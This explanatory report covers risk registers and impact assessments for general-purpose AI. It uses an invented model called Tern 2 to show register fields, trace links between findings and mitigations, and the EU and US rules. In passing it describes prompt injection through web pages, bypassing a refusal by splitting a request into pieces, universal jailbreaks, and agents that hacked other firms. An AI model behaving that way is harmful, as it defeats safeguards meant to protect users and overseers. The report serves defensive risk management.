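# Risk registers and impact assessments for general-purpose AI models: connecting red-team findings and mitigations to tracked risks

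## What risk registers and impact assessments are, and why general-purpose models make them harder

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong in its work. Each entry describes one risk and records its severity, the measures in place against it, who is responsible for it, its current status and the date of its next review. An impact assessment is a structured study of who a project or product could affect, how, and how severely. Engineering firms, hospitals and banks kept such records long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Companies that develop or use AI models have since adopted them, partly by choice and partly because standards and laws now require something similar.

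A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. Risk registers and impact assessments are harder to write for these models because nobody fixes their uses in advance. Both records were developed for things like a bridge or a payroll system, where whoever fills in the form can at least state its purpose.

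### The vocabulary, at a swimming pool

*Risk* has two standard definitions. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. At a public swimming pool, a drowning is a risk under both definitions, but a cold summer that ruins ticket sales is a risk only under ISO 31000.

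*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two definitions and gives the safety one priority for the most advanced AI systems. That seems right. A company that works only from the broad definition can fill a register with real risks to itself, such as lawsuits, bad headlines and lost customers, without recording harms to anyone else.

A *mitigation*, which security and audit texts call a control, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a risk. At a swimming pool, lifeguards, fences and depth markings are mitigations. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately exclude insurance and accepting the risk because neither reduces harm, though many risk managers would count insurance as a way of treating a risk. Insurance pays the pool's owner after a drowning but doesn't make swimmers safer.

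*Inherent risk* is the risk before mitigations, and *residual risk* is what remains after them. At the pool, inherent risk is the chance of a drowning with no lifeguards and no fence, and residual risk is the chance with both in place. The inherent figure in a register is usually a guess, though people tend to record it as if they had measured it. A pool that has always had lifeguards, for example, has no record of what happens without them. AI developers are better off in this one respect, because they can test a model with some of its safeguards switched off.

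The *risk owner* is the named person answerable for a risk. At the pool, that is the manager. The lifeguard carries out a mitigation and the inspector tests it, but neither decides whether the pool opens. ISO's vocabulary gives a risk owner authority as well as accountability, and real registers can usefully be checked against that definition. For example, a manager who cannot close the deep end owns the risk of drowning there in name only.

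*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. For example, testers might try to talk a model into giving instructions that it should refuse to give. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes red-teaming among its minimum expectations for developers, as a way to discover dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities. Red-teaming is much better at discovering problems than at ruling them out. Some swimming pools run a similar test by sinking a dummy in the deep end on a busy afternoon, without warning the lifeguards, and timing how long they take to notice. If a lifeguard spots the dummy, the manager learns only that one lifeguard was alert that afternoon, whereas a miss reveals a definite problem.

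One row of the manager's *risk register* might then record the risk that a swimmer gets into trouble unseen at the deep end. It would rate the risk as serious before mitigations and moderate after, and list the mitigation (a lifeguard on the east chair), the owner (the pool manager) and the review date (before each summer). The *impact assessment* is a different document, which the town council would have commissioned before anyone dug the pool. It would cover who is going to swim there, which neighbours will hear the noise, whether people in wheelchairs can get into the water, where the chlorinated run-off goes, and how badly the pool could affect each group.

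### Where the two records came from

Risk registers come from project management. Managers of large projects logged anything that might delay the work or push it over budget, and enterprise risk management later extended the practice to whole companies so that a board could see the main risks in one place. ISO 31000, first published in 2009 and revised in 2018, describes a general process in which an organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats the ones that are too high. The organisation records and reviews its work throughout, and it usually keeps the records in a register.

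Impact assessments began in environmental law and later spread to data-protection law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before they take major actions. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess the effect of its plans before it handles personal data in ways likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

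Both tools still reflect these origins. Project logs covered risks to the project, while environmental statements covered risks to the river and the people living beside it, who were not in the meeting. An impact assessment is therefore better for finding harm to outsiders, because someone has to identify them. But it describes one moment. If the council's study found that wheelchair users could not reach the changing rooms, a new manager reading it three years later could not tell whether anyone had built the ramp.

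A register can tell the new manager that, if people have kept it up. It holds the sequence of decisions: who accepted which risk, on what evidence, and what changed afterwards. Its weakness is that a row is a line or two of text and involves no investigation, and a risk that nobody thought of has no row at all. So an organisation needs the assessment to supply rows for the register, and it needs the register to notice when the assessment has gone stale. (The division isn't perfectly clean. GDPR Article 35 also calls for a review when the risk changes, so a well-kept data-protection assessment behaves a little like a register.)

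### Why general-purpose models strain both

Much of the difficulty comes from having to state a system's intended use. Risk management starts with what a system is for, then considers unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Existing AI standards mostly assume that this is possible. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, address narrow AI, meaning systems with one job. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Listing the people a system affects is hard for the same reason. For self-driving cars, IEEE 7010, an engineering standard they cite, lists drivers, pedestrians, taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. A diligent person could work through that list, but the equivalent for a language model would include almost everyone.

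Not knowing the settings in which a model will be used is as much a problem for the register as for the assessment. A likelihood is the chance that something will happen in a given setting, to a given number of people, over a given period. A developer that doesn't know the settings can still write "medium" in the likelihood column, but it's hard to say what "medium" measures.

Another difficulty is that many products can be built on one model. Suppose a hospital builds a patient chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The developer tested the model without seeing the hospital's patients, and the hospital hasn't seen the test results, so each could reasonably leave "the chatbot gives a wrong dose" for the other's register. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is meant to work out its role relative to an AI system (producer, provider, customer and so on). But Ziosi and colleagues observe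 that some companies hold several roles at once, that customers retrain the models they buy, and that no standard method exists for listing what each product depends on or who is responsible where two parts meet.

Barrett and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that an organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. The rule is sensible, though it requires each party to know what the others know. It also doesn't clearly assign responsibility for correlated failures, in which a flaw in a model may appear in every product built on it at the same time. Barrett and colleagues count these failures among the ways a model could do severe or even catastrophic harm. The hospital's register would list one faulty chatbot, and often nobody can see all the affected products and so judge the size of the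 problem.

The last difficulty is that the model keeps changing. A council can assess a pool once because the pool stays the same from May to August. A developer replaces or updates its model, or gives it new tools such as a web browser, and its abilities change with each version. An accurate assessment of the old version may therefore describe a model that people no longer use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the standards tell organisations to set scope and objectives early in a system's life but also recommend continual revision. They ask when an organisation could be confident that it knows enough about such a changeable system to set objectives at all.

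Registers handle this somewhat better than assessments do, because a register can list a risk without a score. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. Leaving the score blank and setting a review date is better than making up a number.

### Which rules ask for these records, as of December 2026

Two of the best-known instruments, the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the framework in January 2023. It has four functions: Govern (policies and roles), Map (finding risks in context), Measure (testing) and Manage (deciding what to do). In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile, which suggests actions for models that produce text, images and other content. Neither document binds anyone by itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published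 in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a risk assessment and an assessment of impacts on people, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on the latter. ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that adopt it or promise a customer they will, but outside auditors can certify them against it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models (the companies that put them on the EU market) began on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, and for one with systemic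 risk it is more than 10²⁵. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had that power since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a channel through which companies that build on a model, such as the hospital in the example above, can report the model's provider.

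The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission put the number of recipients at more than 30. Such requests come before any formal investigation. By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

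Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as adequate. Signatories that provide systemic-risk models commit, among other things, to write a safety framework, report on each model and clearly assign who owns which risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and CSET noted that it had said it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this by other means.

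The Act has its own impact assessment, but the requirement does not apply yet. Article 27 will require public bodies and some private organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use certain "high-risk" systems, for instance in credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for listed uses, including Article 27, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments, consolidated in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also let organisations reuse parts of a GDPR assessment for the new one. They leave unchanged Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. So in December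 2026 the AI Office can already ask a developer how it tracks systemic risk, while the hospital's duty to study the effects on its patients comes, for now, mainly from the GDPR.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both put their heaviest duties on developers that build "frontier" models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The New York law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. SB 53 targets catastrophes, which the statute defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure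 more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a biased hiring tool falls outside its scope.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation. Registration opened in November for large developers, who must complete it by 1 January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law. Illinois has passed a similar act, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The California and New York laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so a hospital that only rents one has no duty under either law to keep a risk register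 or carry out an assessment.

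## What a register entry contains and how entries are linked

NIST publishes a template for a register entry. It is written for cybersecurity, but most of the fields would suit other risks just as well, including those from AI models. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version, which has twelve fields. The entry below fills them in for an invented example in which a developer has released a general-purpose model called Tern 2 and worries that criminals will use it for fraud.

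| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk | R1 |
| Priority | How critical the entry is, relative to the others | High (provisional) |
| Risk description | A short scenario, in consistent wording | A criminal uses Tern 2 to write thousands of personalised scam messages, and people who believe them lose money |
| Risk category | A theme that groups entries | Misuse |
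| Likelihood | The chance of the scenario, before any new response | Blank for now |
| Impact | The consequences, if nobody does anything more | Blank for now |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | Blank for now |
| Response type | For example accept, avoid, transfer or mitigate | Mitigate |
| Response cost | An estimate | Two engineers for three months |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Check business customers' identities; filter requests and answers |
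| Risk owner | Who is accountable | Head of trust and safety |
| Status | The current condition of the risk | Open |

The description is the most important part of an entry. Quinn and colleagues say it should give a full scenario, with a source of uncertainty, any conditions that make trouble more likely, the things affected and the expected result. In their example, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that has no protective pipe, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems go down. A one-word description such as "fraud" would not give testers a scenario to test.

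The likelihood and impact fields hold current risk, which is the risk with existing measures in place but before any new response. Quinn and colleagues prefer this to inherent risk because most organisations have already done something about a risk by the time they record it. Using current risk also means assessors don't have to guess how large the risk would be without those measures. An organisation can add a field for residual risk and another for the residual risk it is aiming for.

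The template has no field for dates or test results. Quinn and colleagues put the dates in a separate *risk detail record*, along with the assumptions behind the scores, the people who took part in each decision, and the detailed plans. This keeps the register short enough to read, but each row needs a link to its record.

### The fields that AI adds

Test results for an AI model go out of date quickly, so its register entries also need fields in the row itself for the model version, the product configuration, the evidence, and the date of the last test.

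A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers red-team an early version and then the final one, because fine-tuning (a round of further training) can introduce new vulnerabilities. If a row doesn't give the version, a reader can't tell whether "tested" refers to the model that customers are using.

The *product configuration* is everything the developer adds around the model, such as standing instructions, filters and tools, and it can determine whether a risk exists. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a register for AI agents, systems that act on their own, for example by running code or browsing the web. One sample entry is prompt injection through malicious websites, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. Suppose that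 Tern 2 can search the web in the developer's own chat app, but not when other companies reach it through an API (a connection that lets their software use the model). Then only the chat app has this risk, even though the model is the same in both cases.

The evidence field should link to the test results themselves, since a note such as "tested, fine" can't be checked. The test date matters even when the version hasn't changed, because people keep finding new ways past safeguards and the developer may have altered a filter in the meantime. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard summary sheet for AI systems and asked 23 students what they thought of it. Respondents suggested adding tests, bugs, issues and the date of testing, among other things.

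Barrett and colleagues would also have the register list events that should trigger a new assessment, such as a mitigation not working as expected, a capability arriving earlier than planned, or a near miss. If the register gave only a review date, these events would not prompt a reassessment before then.

With these fields added and the scores left out for now, the developer's register for Tern 2 has four entries:

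| ID | Scenario | Type | Configuration | Owner | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Fraud at scale: a criminal uses the model to write thousands of personalised scam messages | Misuse | API | Head of trust and safety | March 2026, on Tern 2 |
| R2 | Help with dangerous biology: a user without training gets expert guidance on making a pathogen, by asking what look like ordinary laboratory questions | Dual-use | Chat app and API | Head of safety research | March 2026, on Tern 2 |
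| R3 | Disclosure of personal data from training: the model reproduces a private person's details | Privacy | Chat app and API | Head of data | June 2025, on Tern 1 |
| R4 | Unequal treatment of job applicants: an employer's hiring tool, built on the model, ranks equally qualified people differently by ethnicity or sex | Bias | API, inside customers' products | None | Never |

R2 is a dual-use risk because the same laboratory knowledge also helps medical researchers. R4 has no owner because each company has left it to the other, as with the hospital's chatbot.

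### Why findings and mitigations need their own tables

Recording a test result in the row of the risk it concerns works only when the result concerns a single risk. Suppose Tern 2 refuses a harmful request, but answers every question when testers split the request into harmless-looking ones. A fraudster could use that trick, and so could someone interested in pathogens. If the testers enter the result under both R1 and R2, sooner or later somebody will fix the problem, update one row and forget the other.

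Mitigations overlap even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer. The framework lists mitigations separately under each risk, and many recur. Identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, and filters appear under both cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft appears under both of those and under AI that speeds up AI research. This repetition does no harm in a policy document, but in a register, if the monitoring broke down, someone would have to search the rows for every risk that depended on it.

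The mitigations that recur across risks in METR's sample differ in how strong they have to be. For cyberattacks, the filtering only has to be "best-effort". For chemical and biological weapons, the filters must robustly stop harmful outputs, and the developer must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on all harmful requests. The same filter can therefore be good enough for one risk and inadequate for another, so it helps to note on each link between a mitigation and a risk how strong the mitigation has to be for that risk.

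The usual solution in database design is to give each kind of thing its own table and to record the connections separately. A register then needs four types of record:

| Record | What it holds | What it links to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Scenario, category, scores, status, review date | Its owner, findings and mitigations |
| Finding | What the testers did, the result, model version, configuration, date | The risks it bears on and the mitigations it tested |
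| Mitigation | What it does, where it runs, when it started | The risks it serves and the findings that test it |
| Owner | Name, job, what the person has authority to decide | The risks that the person owns |

Owners have their own records because people change jobs. If the head of data leaves, the developer can list everything that person owned in one step instead of searching every row for a name.

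The connections, called *trace links*, are listed as pairs, such as F1 with R1 and F1 with R2. For Tern 2, the developer has three findings and three mitigations.

| ID | Record | Trace links |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tern 2 refused a harmful request but answered it in pieces (API, March 2026) | R1, R2, M2 |
| F2 | Tern 1 reproduced a private person's phone number (API, June 2025) | R3 |
| F3 | Tern 2 followed instructions hidden in a web page (chat app, April 2026) | None |
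| M1 | Identity checks on business customers | R1, R2 |
| M2 | Filter on requests and answers | R1, R2, F1 |
| M3 | Removal of personal details from Tern 2's training data | R3 |

### Searching for gaps

The links make gaps easy to find. To identify risks that nobody has tested, the developer lists every risk and removes those linked to a finding. For Tern 2, this leaves R4. The same method identifies entries without an owner (also R4) and mitigations without evidence (M1 and M3).

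It also turns up F3, a finding attached to no risk. An unattached finding may be trivial, or the register may be missing an entry. In this case, the register has no entry for attackers who take over the chat app through a web page. The developer learned of this problem from a test rather than from a planning meeting.

These searches miss some problems. R3 counts as tested because of F2, but F2 comes from a test of Tern 1. The developer then removed personal details from the training data for Tern 2, and nobody repeated the test. To catch this, the search has to compare the version in each finding with the version now on sale. The search for mitigations without evidence also leaves out M2, because F1 counts as evidence even though it shows the filter failing. Someone still has to read the findings to identify bad results.

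Finding untested risks also depends on testers recording the tests that found no problems. Many teams record only failures, so when a risk has no findings, readers of the register can't tell whether the model passed every test or nobody tested for that risk.

Links can also be wrong. Someone who wants a clean list before an audit can hide the gap by linking F3 to R1, which is also about criminals. A fairly effective remedy is to record who made each link and when, and to have someone else check a sample.

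### Making the records machine-readable

A small company can keep all of this in an ordinary spreadsheet, with one sheet for each type of record and one more for the links. Quinn and colleagues mention sharing registers as spreadsheet files or as JSON, a plain-text data format. NIST (2021) published JSON templates for the register and the risk detail record with the original edition of a companion volume.

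Organisations that share a file format can still use different terms for the same risk. A hospital that rents Tern 2 might list "wrong dose" where the developer lists "hallucination", and software can't match the two. Several projects try to solve this with an *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of thing that records can describe and the possible relations between them.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes an ontology called AIRO, with 56 kinds of thing and 61 relations. In AIRO, a system has a risk, the risk has sources and a direct consequence, and the consequence has an impact on people, society or the environment. Separating consequence from impact addresses a complaint that ISO's standards concentrate on the organisation and neglect the people it might harm. A mitigation can attach at any point along this path. For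 R4, the developer could correct skewed training data (a source), or the employer could let rejected applicants appeal, which would reduce the impact. Both would count as mitigations in an ordinary register, but only correcting the data would make the rankings fairer.

Golpayegani and colleagues used AIRO to describe an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's facial recognition check for drivers, and a Spanish police system that predicts domestic violence, along with the risks of each. They built these records themselves from written descriptions and did not apply AIRO in a working organisation. There is better evidence that other people find it useful. Of 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, and a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, has merged it into a wider vocabulary for data protection and AI. But AIRO covers AI systems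 with a particular use. Golpayegani and colleagues excluded general-purpose models because the AI Act has a different risk-management process for them. The core concepts defined in the paper don't include red-team findings or risk owners, so a developer would have to add both.

AI Cards, the summary sheet that Golpayegani and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses AIRO to pair a page for human readers with a machine-readable version. The page covers a system's intended use, its components, its risks and the measures against them, with a version number and date. Users can query the machine-readable version to check, for example, whether any measure addresses a system's effect on the right to non-discrimination. For R4, they would find none. An organisation can also replace a mitigation that has stopped working without rewriting the document. The 23 students gave the proposal an average usability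 score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average, and they tended to think that users would need technical help. The students had just seen the format in a presentation, and their answers can't show whether a busy team would keep its cards up to date.

IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, since renamed AI Atlas Nexus, comes closest to a tool that a company could use today. It maps risks in different published lists to one another, so that "hallucination" in IBM's list connects to "confabulation" in NIST's (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). It also links risks to benchmarks, recommended actions, and detectors, which are programs that run beside a model and flag problems such as prompt injection. Companies can add their own risks and links. In the online version, a user types in a planned use, such as a chatbot that assesses patients'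 symptoms. A language model suggests which risks apply, the user reviews them, and the tool shows the mitigations and benchmarks linked to each (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, *Risk Atlas Nexus*, 2026).

This is a working demonstration, with more than 5,700 visits and informal feedback that Vejsbjerg and colleagues call positive, but they give no figures for how often the language model picks the right risks. The links in Nexus also differ from those in a register. A developer can learn from Nexus that filters are a recognised defence against prompt injection, whereas F1 is a record that a particular filter, on a particular version, let something through in March. A company could reasonably use Nexus to draft its list of risks and mitigations, but it would still have to supply the findings.

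None of the Tern 2 tables link mitigations to the policy requirements behind them. The software company Red Hat announced an open-source project in August 2026, called asago, that aims to keep an audit trail from each mitigation back to its policy requirement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026). This would help a company show a regulator why a filter exists, or identify which filters it can drop when a rule changes.

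### A few broad entries or many narrow ones

R1 covers all kinds of fraud. The developer could instead have written separate entries for schemes such as fake invoices, romance scams and cloned voices, or combined R1 and R2 into one entry called "misuse".

Broad entries are easy to read but can hide gaps in mitigation. In a single "misuse" entry, the identity checks on business customers (M1) would appear to mitigate the whole risk, although people who use the chat app never go through them. A broad entry is also hard to score, because one score must cover both common minor harms and rare severe ones.

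Narrow entries are easier to test, but they multiply, and people stop maintaining them. They can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 4% chance of a major fraud in the next year, and its policy is to accept any risk below 1%. As a single entry, the fraud needs attention. If that entry is split evenly into ten kinds of scam, each has a chance of about 0.4%, so the policy accepts all ten, even though the total is still about 4%. This can happen without any dishonesty, when a conscientious person makes the list more detailed.

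Khoo and colleagues organize their entries for AI agents around what an agent can do, such as searching the internet or making payments. Each entry must name the part of the system involved, the way it fails and the resulting harm. They argue against writing controls for each tool, because several search tools do much the same job, while a single connection to a code-hosting site lets an agent both read code and change it. Rules for every tool would also soon be obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive.

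Combining those three elements mechanically produces some nonsensical risks, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those that research or industry cases support. That is sensible for an organisation deploying fairly ordinary agents, but riskier for the developer of a new model, because the model may do things that nobody has documented. One example, among the hard-to-measure risks that Barrett and colleagues want in the register, is that training to align a model with human values has failed in some hidden way.

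A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts need different mitigations, tests or owners. METR's sample framework does something similar under loss of control. It separates a model that could speed up AI research from one that could sabotage its developer's safety work, since the abilities involved may differ, and it gives each its own mitigations. R1 can stay whole for now because the identity checks and the filter apply to most scams anyone would run through the API. Cloned voices would need their own entry if Tern 2 could generate speech.

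Large organisations can have both levels of detail. In NIST's scheme, each important system has its own register, and the organisation combines the entries by category into a shorter list for senior management. The board might then see one line for misuse, while the testers work from the dozen scenarios beneath it. The shorter list depends on each entry having the right category. If someone files the missing entry for F3 under "IT security" when similar attacks are under "misuse", the board's line for misuse will leave it out.

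## Finding and describing the risks

A published catalogue is a better starting point for a developer's list of risks than a brainstorming meeting, where people will mostly name the risks they already work on.

### Three catalogues compared

Three catalogues are particularly useful for general-purpose models. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues maintain a risk database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which they describe in *The AI risk repository* (2026). The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a much shorter list. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the causes of risks and possible remedies.

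| Catalogue | Size | Structure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists | Sorted by cause, and again by subject (7 domains, 24 subdomains) | A shared reference for researchers, companies, auditors and regulators |
| NIST | 12 risks | One flat list, followed by suggested actions | Helping organisations manage generative AI |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 7 chapters | Causes and measures, from model development to impacts | A checklist for engineers, and text that standards writers can copy |

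Many of the 1,725 risks in the MIT database overlap because people use different words for the same problem, which is partly why Slattery and colleagues built it. For a first list, it's easier to go through the 24 subdomains and open the database only where one seems to apply. R1, the fraud entry for Tern 2, belongs under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Each database entry includes a quotation and page number from the original list, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so the developer can check the meaning in the source.

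A small team could get through NIST's twelve risks in an afternoon. They include data privacy, harmful bias, and confabulation, which means stating false things confidently. Fraud has no heading of its own, and phishing appears under information security, so someone reading quickly might not think of R1. NIST also included only risks that had evidence in mid-2024, leaving out speculative ones from more advanced systems. None of the twelve is about people losing control of a model. That was defensible for a government list in 2024, but it is a serious gap for a developer using the list in December 2026. NIST is now revising the parent framework.

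The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues starts earlier, with *risk sources*, meaning anything that can give rise to a risk. One is the difficulty of filtering huge collections of web text, which could explain how a private phone number got into Tern 1's training data (R3). The catalogue describes each measure but not when to use it. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it is not exhaustive and recommend using it alongside experienced specialists.

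They also object that MIT's subject domains mix causes with effects, because one domain covers failures and limitations of AI systems, which can cause the harms in several of the others. The objection is fair, and it matters for a register. A hospital that lists "unreliable model" and "wrong dose" as two risks has probably recorded one problem twice.

### The procedure in the Code of Practice

Someone has to choose among the candidate risks in a catalogue. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other working-group chairs and vice-chairs drew up in 2025, sets out a procedure for this. The procedure applies to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, and we assume for now that Tern 2 is one of these models.

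Under Measure 2.1, the developer first lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. These fall under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The developer must also draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, and concentration of power. It takes into account research and incident databases, what it knows about its own and similar models, and any relevant information the AI Office has given it or published.

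Next, the developer analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread that impact at scale through the products built on the model. Other characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that arrives faster than anyone can respond or that nobody can reverse. Possible sources include what the model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances of its release, such as the tools it can access and how many people use it.

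The developer then selects the systemic risks on the basis of this analysis. It must also add four *specified* risks, whatever the analysis showed:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials significantly easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
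- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The four Tern 2 entries would fare quite differently:

| Entry | Route into the procedure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| R1, fraud | Harmful manipulation, if thousands of scam targets count as a large population | Arguable |
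| R2, dangerous biology | A specified risk | On the list |
| R3, personal data | A candidate, under privacy | Probably off, because the older and weaker Tern 1 leaked data too |
| R4, job applicants | A candidate, under discrimination | Probably off, because much simpler hiring software can discriminate |

R3 and R4 should stay in the register even if they drop off the Code's list, because they can still hurt people and other laws cover them. The developer should also record why it left them off the list, since the reason may stop being true. The exercise also shows that Tern 2's register doesn't cover loss of control or cyber offence.

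Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk and must decide for itself how many to write and how detailed to make them.

### Turning a label into a scenario

A *risk scenario* is a written description of how a cause leads to an event and then to a harm. A good check is whether two testers working independently would set up roughly the same test from it. The one-line descriptions in the register would probably fail this check because they leave out details a tester needs, such as how the criminal gets access and how much of the work the model does.

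| Part | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Fraud | Privacy |
| Cause | A small group with little technical skill gets access to the API through a business account | A web page with a private person's phone number went into the training data |
| Event | Tern 2 writes a different message to each of several thousand people, and answers those who reply | A stranger asks the chat app for the number, with web search off, and Tern 2 gives the real one |
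| Harm | Some of the recipients send money | The person gets threatening calls |
| What to test | How often Tern 2 does this work, and how much time it saves the group | How often Tern 2 gives correct numbers for people in the training data, compared with people who aren't in it |

For R1, the test covers only the event. Testers can't let real people lose their savings, so the developer has to estimate the harm from other evidence, such as police figures on scams. Measuring the time saved matters because criminals wrote scam messages long before Tern 2 existed. If the group could do the same work just as quickly without Tern 2, the model adds little to the risk.

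MIT's privacy subdomain groups leaking personal information with obtaining it and correctly inferring it, but these are separate problems for a developer. R3 specifies "with web search off" because removing personal details from the training data (M3) does not affect a phone number that the model finds on a live web page. The comparison group accounts for cases where a model makes up a phone number that happens to be right.

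The drawback of precise scenarios is that a good result covers only the path described. Tern 2 could pass every phone-number test and still reveal someone's medical history. Most risks therefore need several scenarios, and the developer should add one for each path that needs its own test.

### How developers choose what to track

A developer's safety framework, its published policy for severe risks, covers far fewer risks than a full register. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely:

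- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
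- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

Three areas meet all five conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework is still in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's top level, in its upcoming model Astra.

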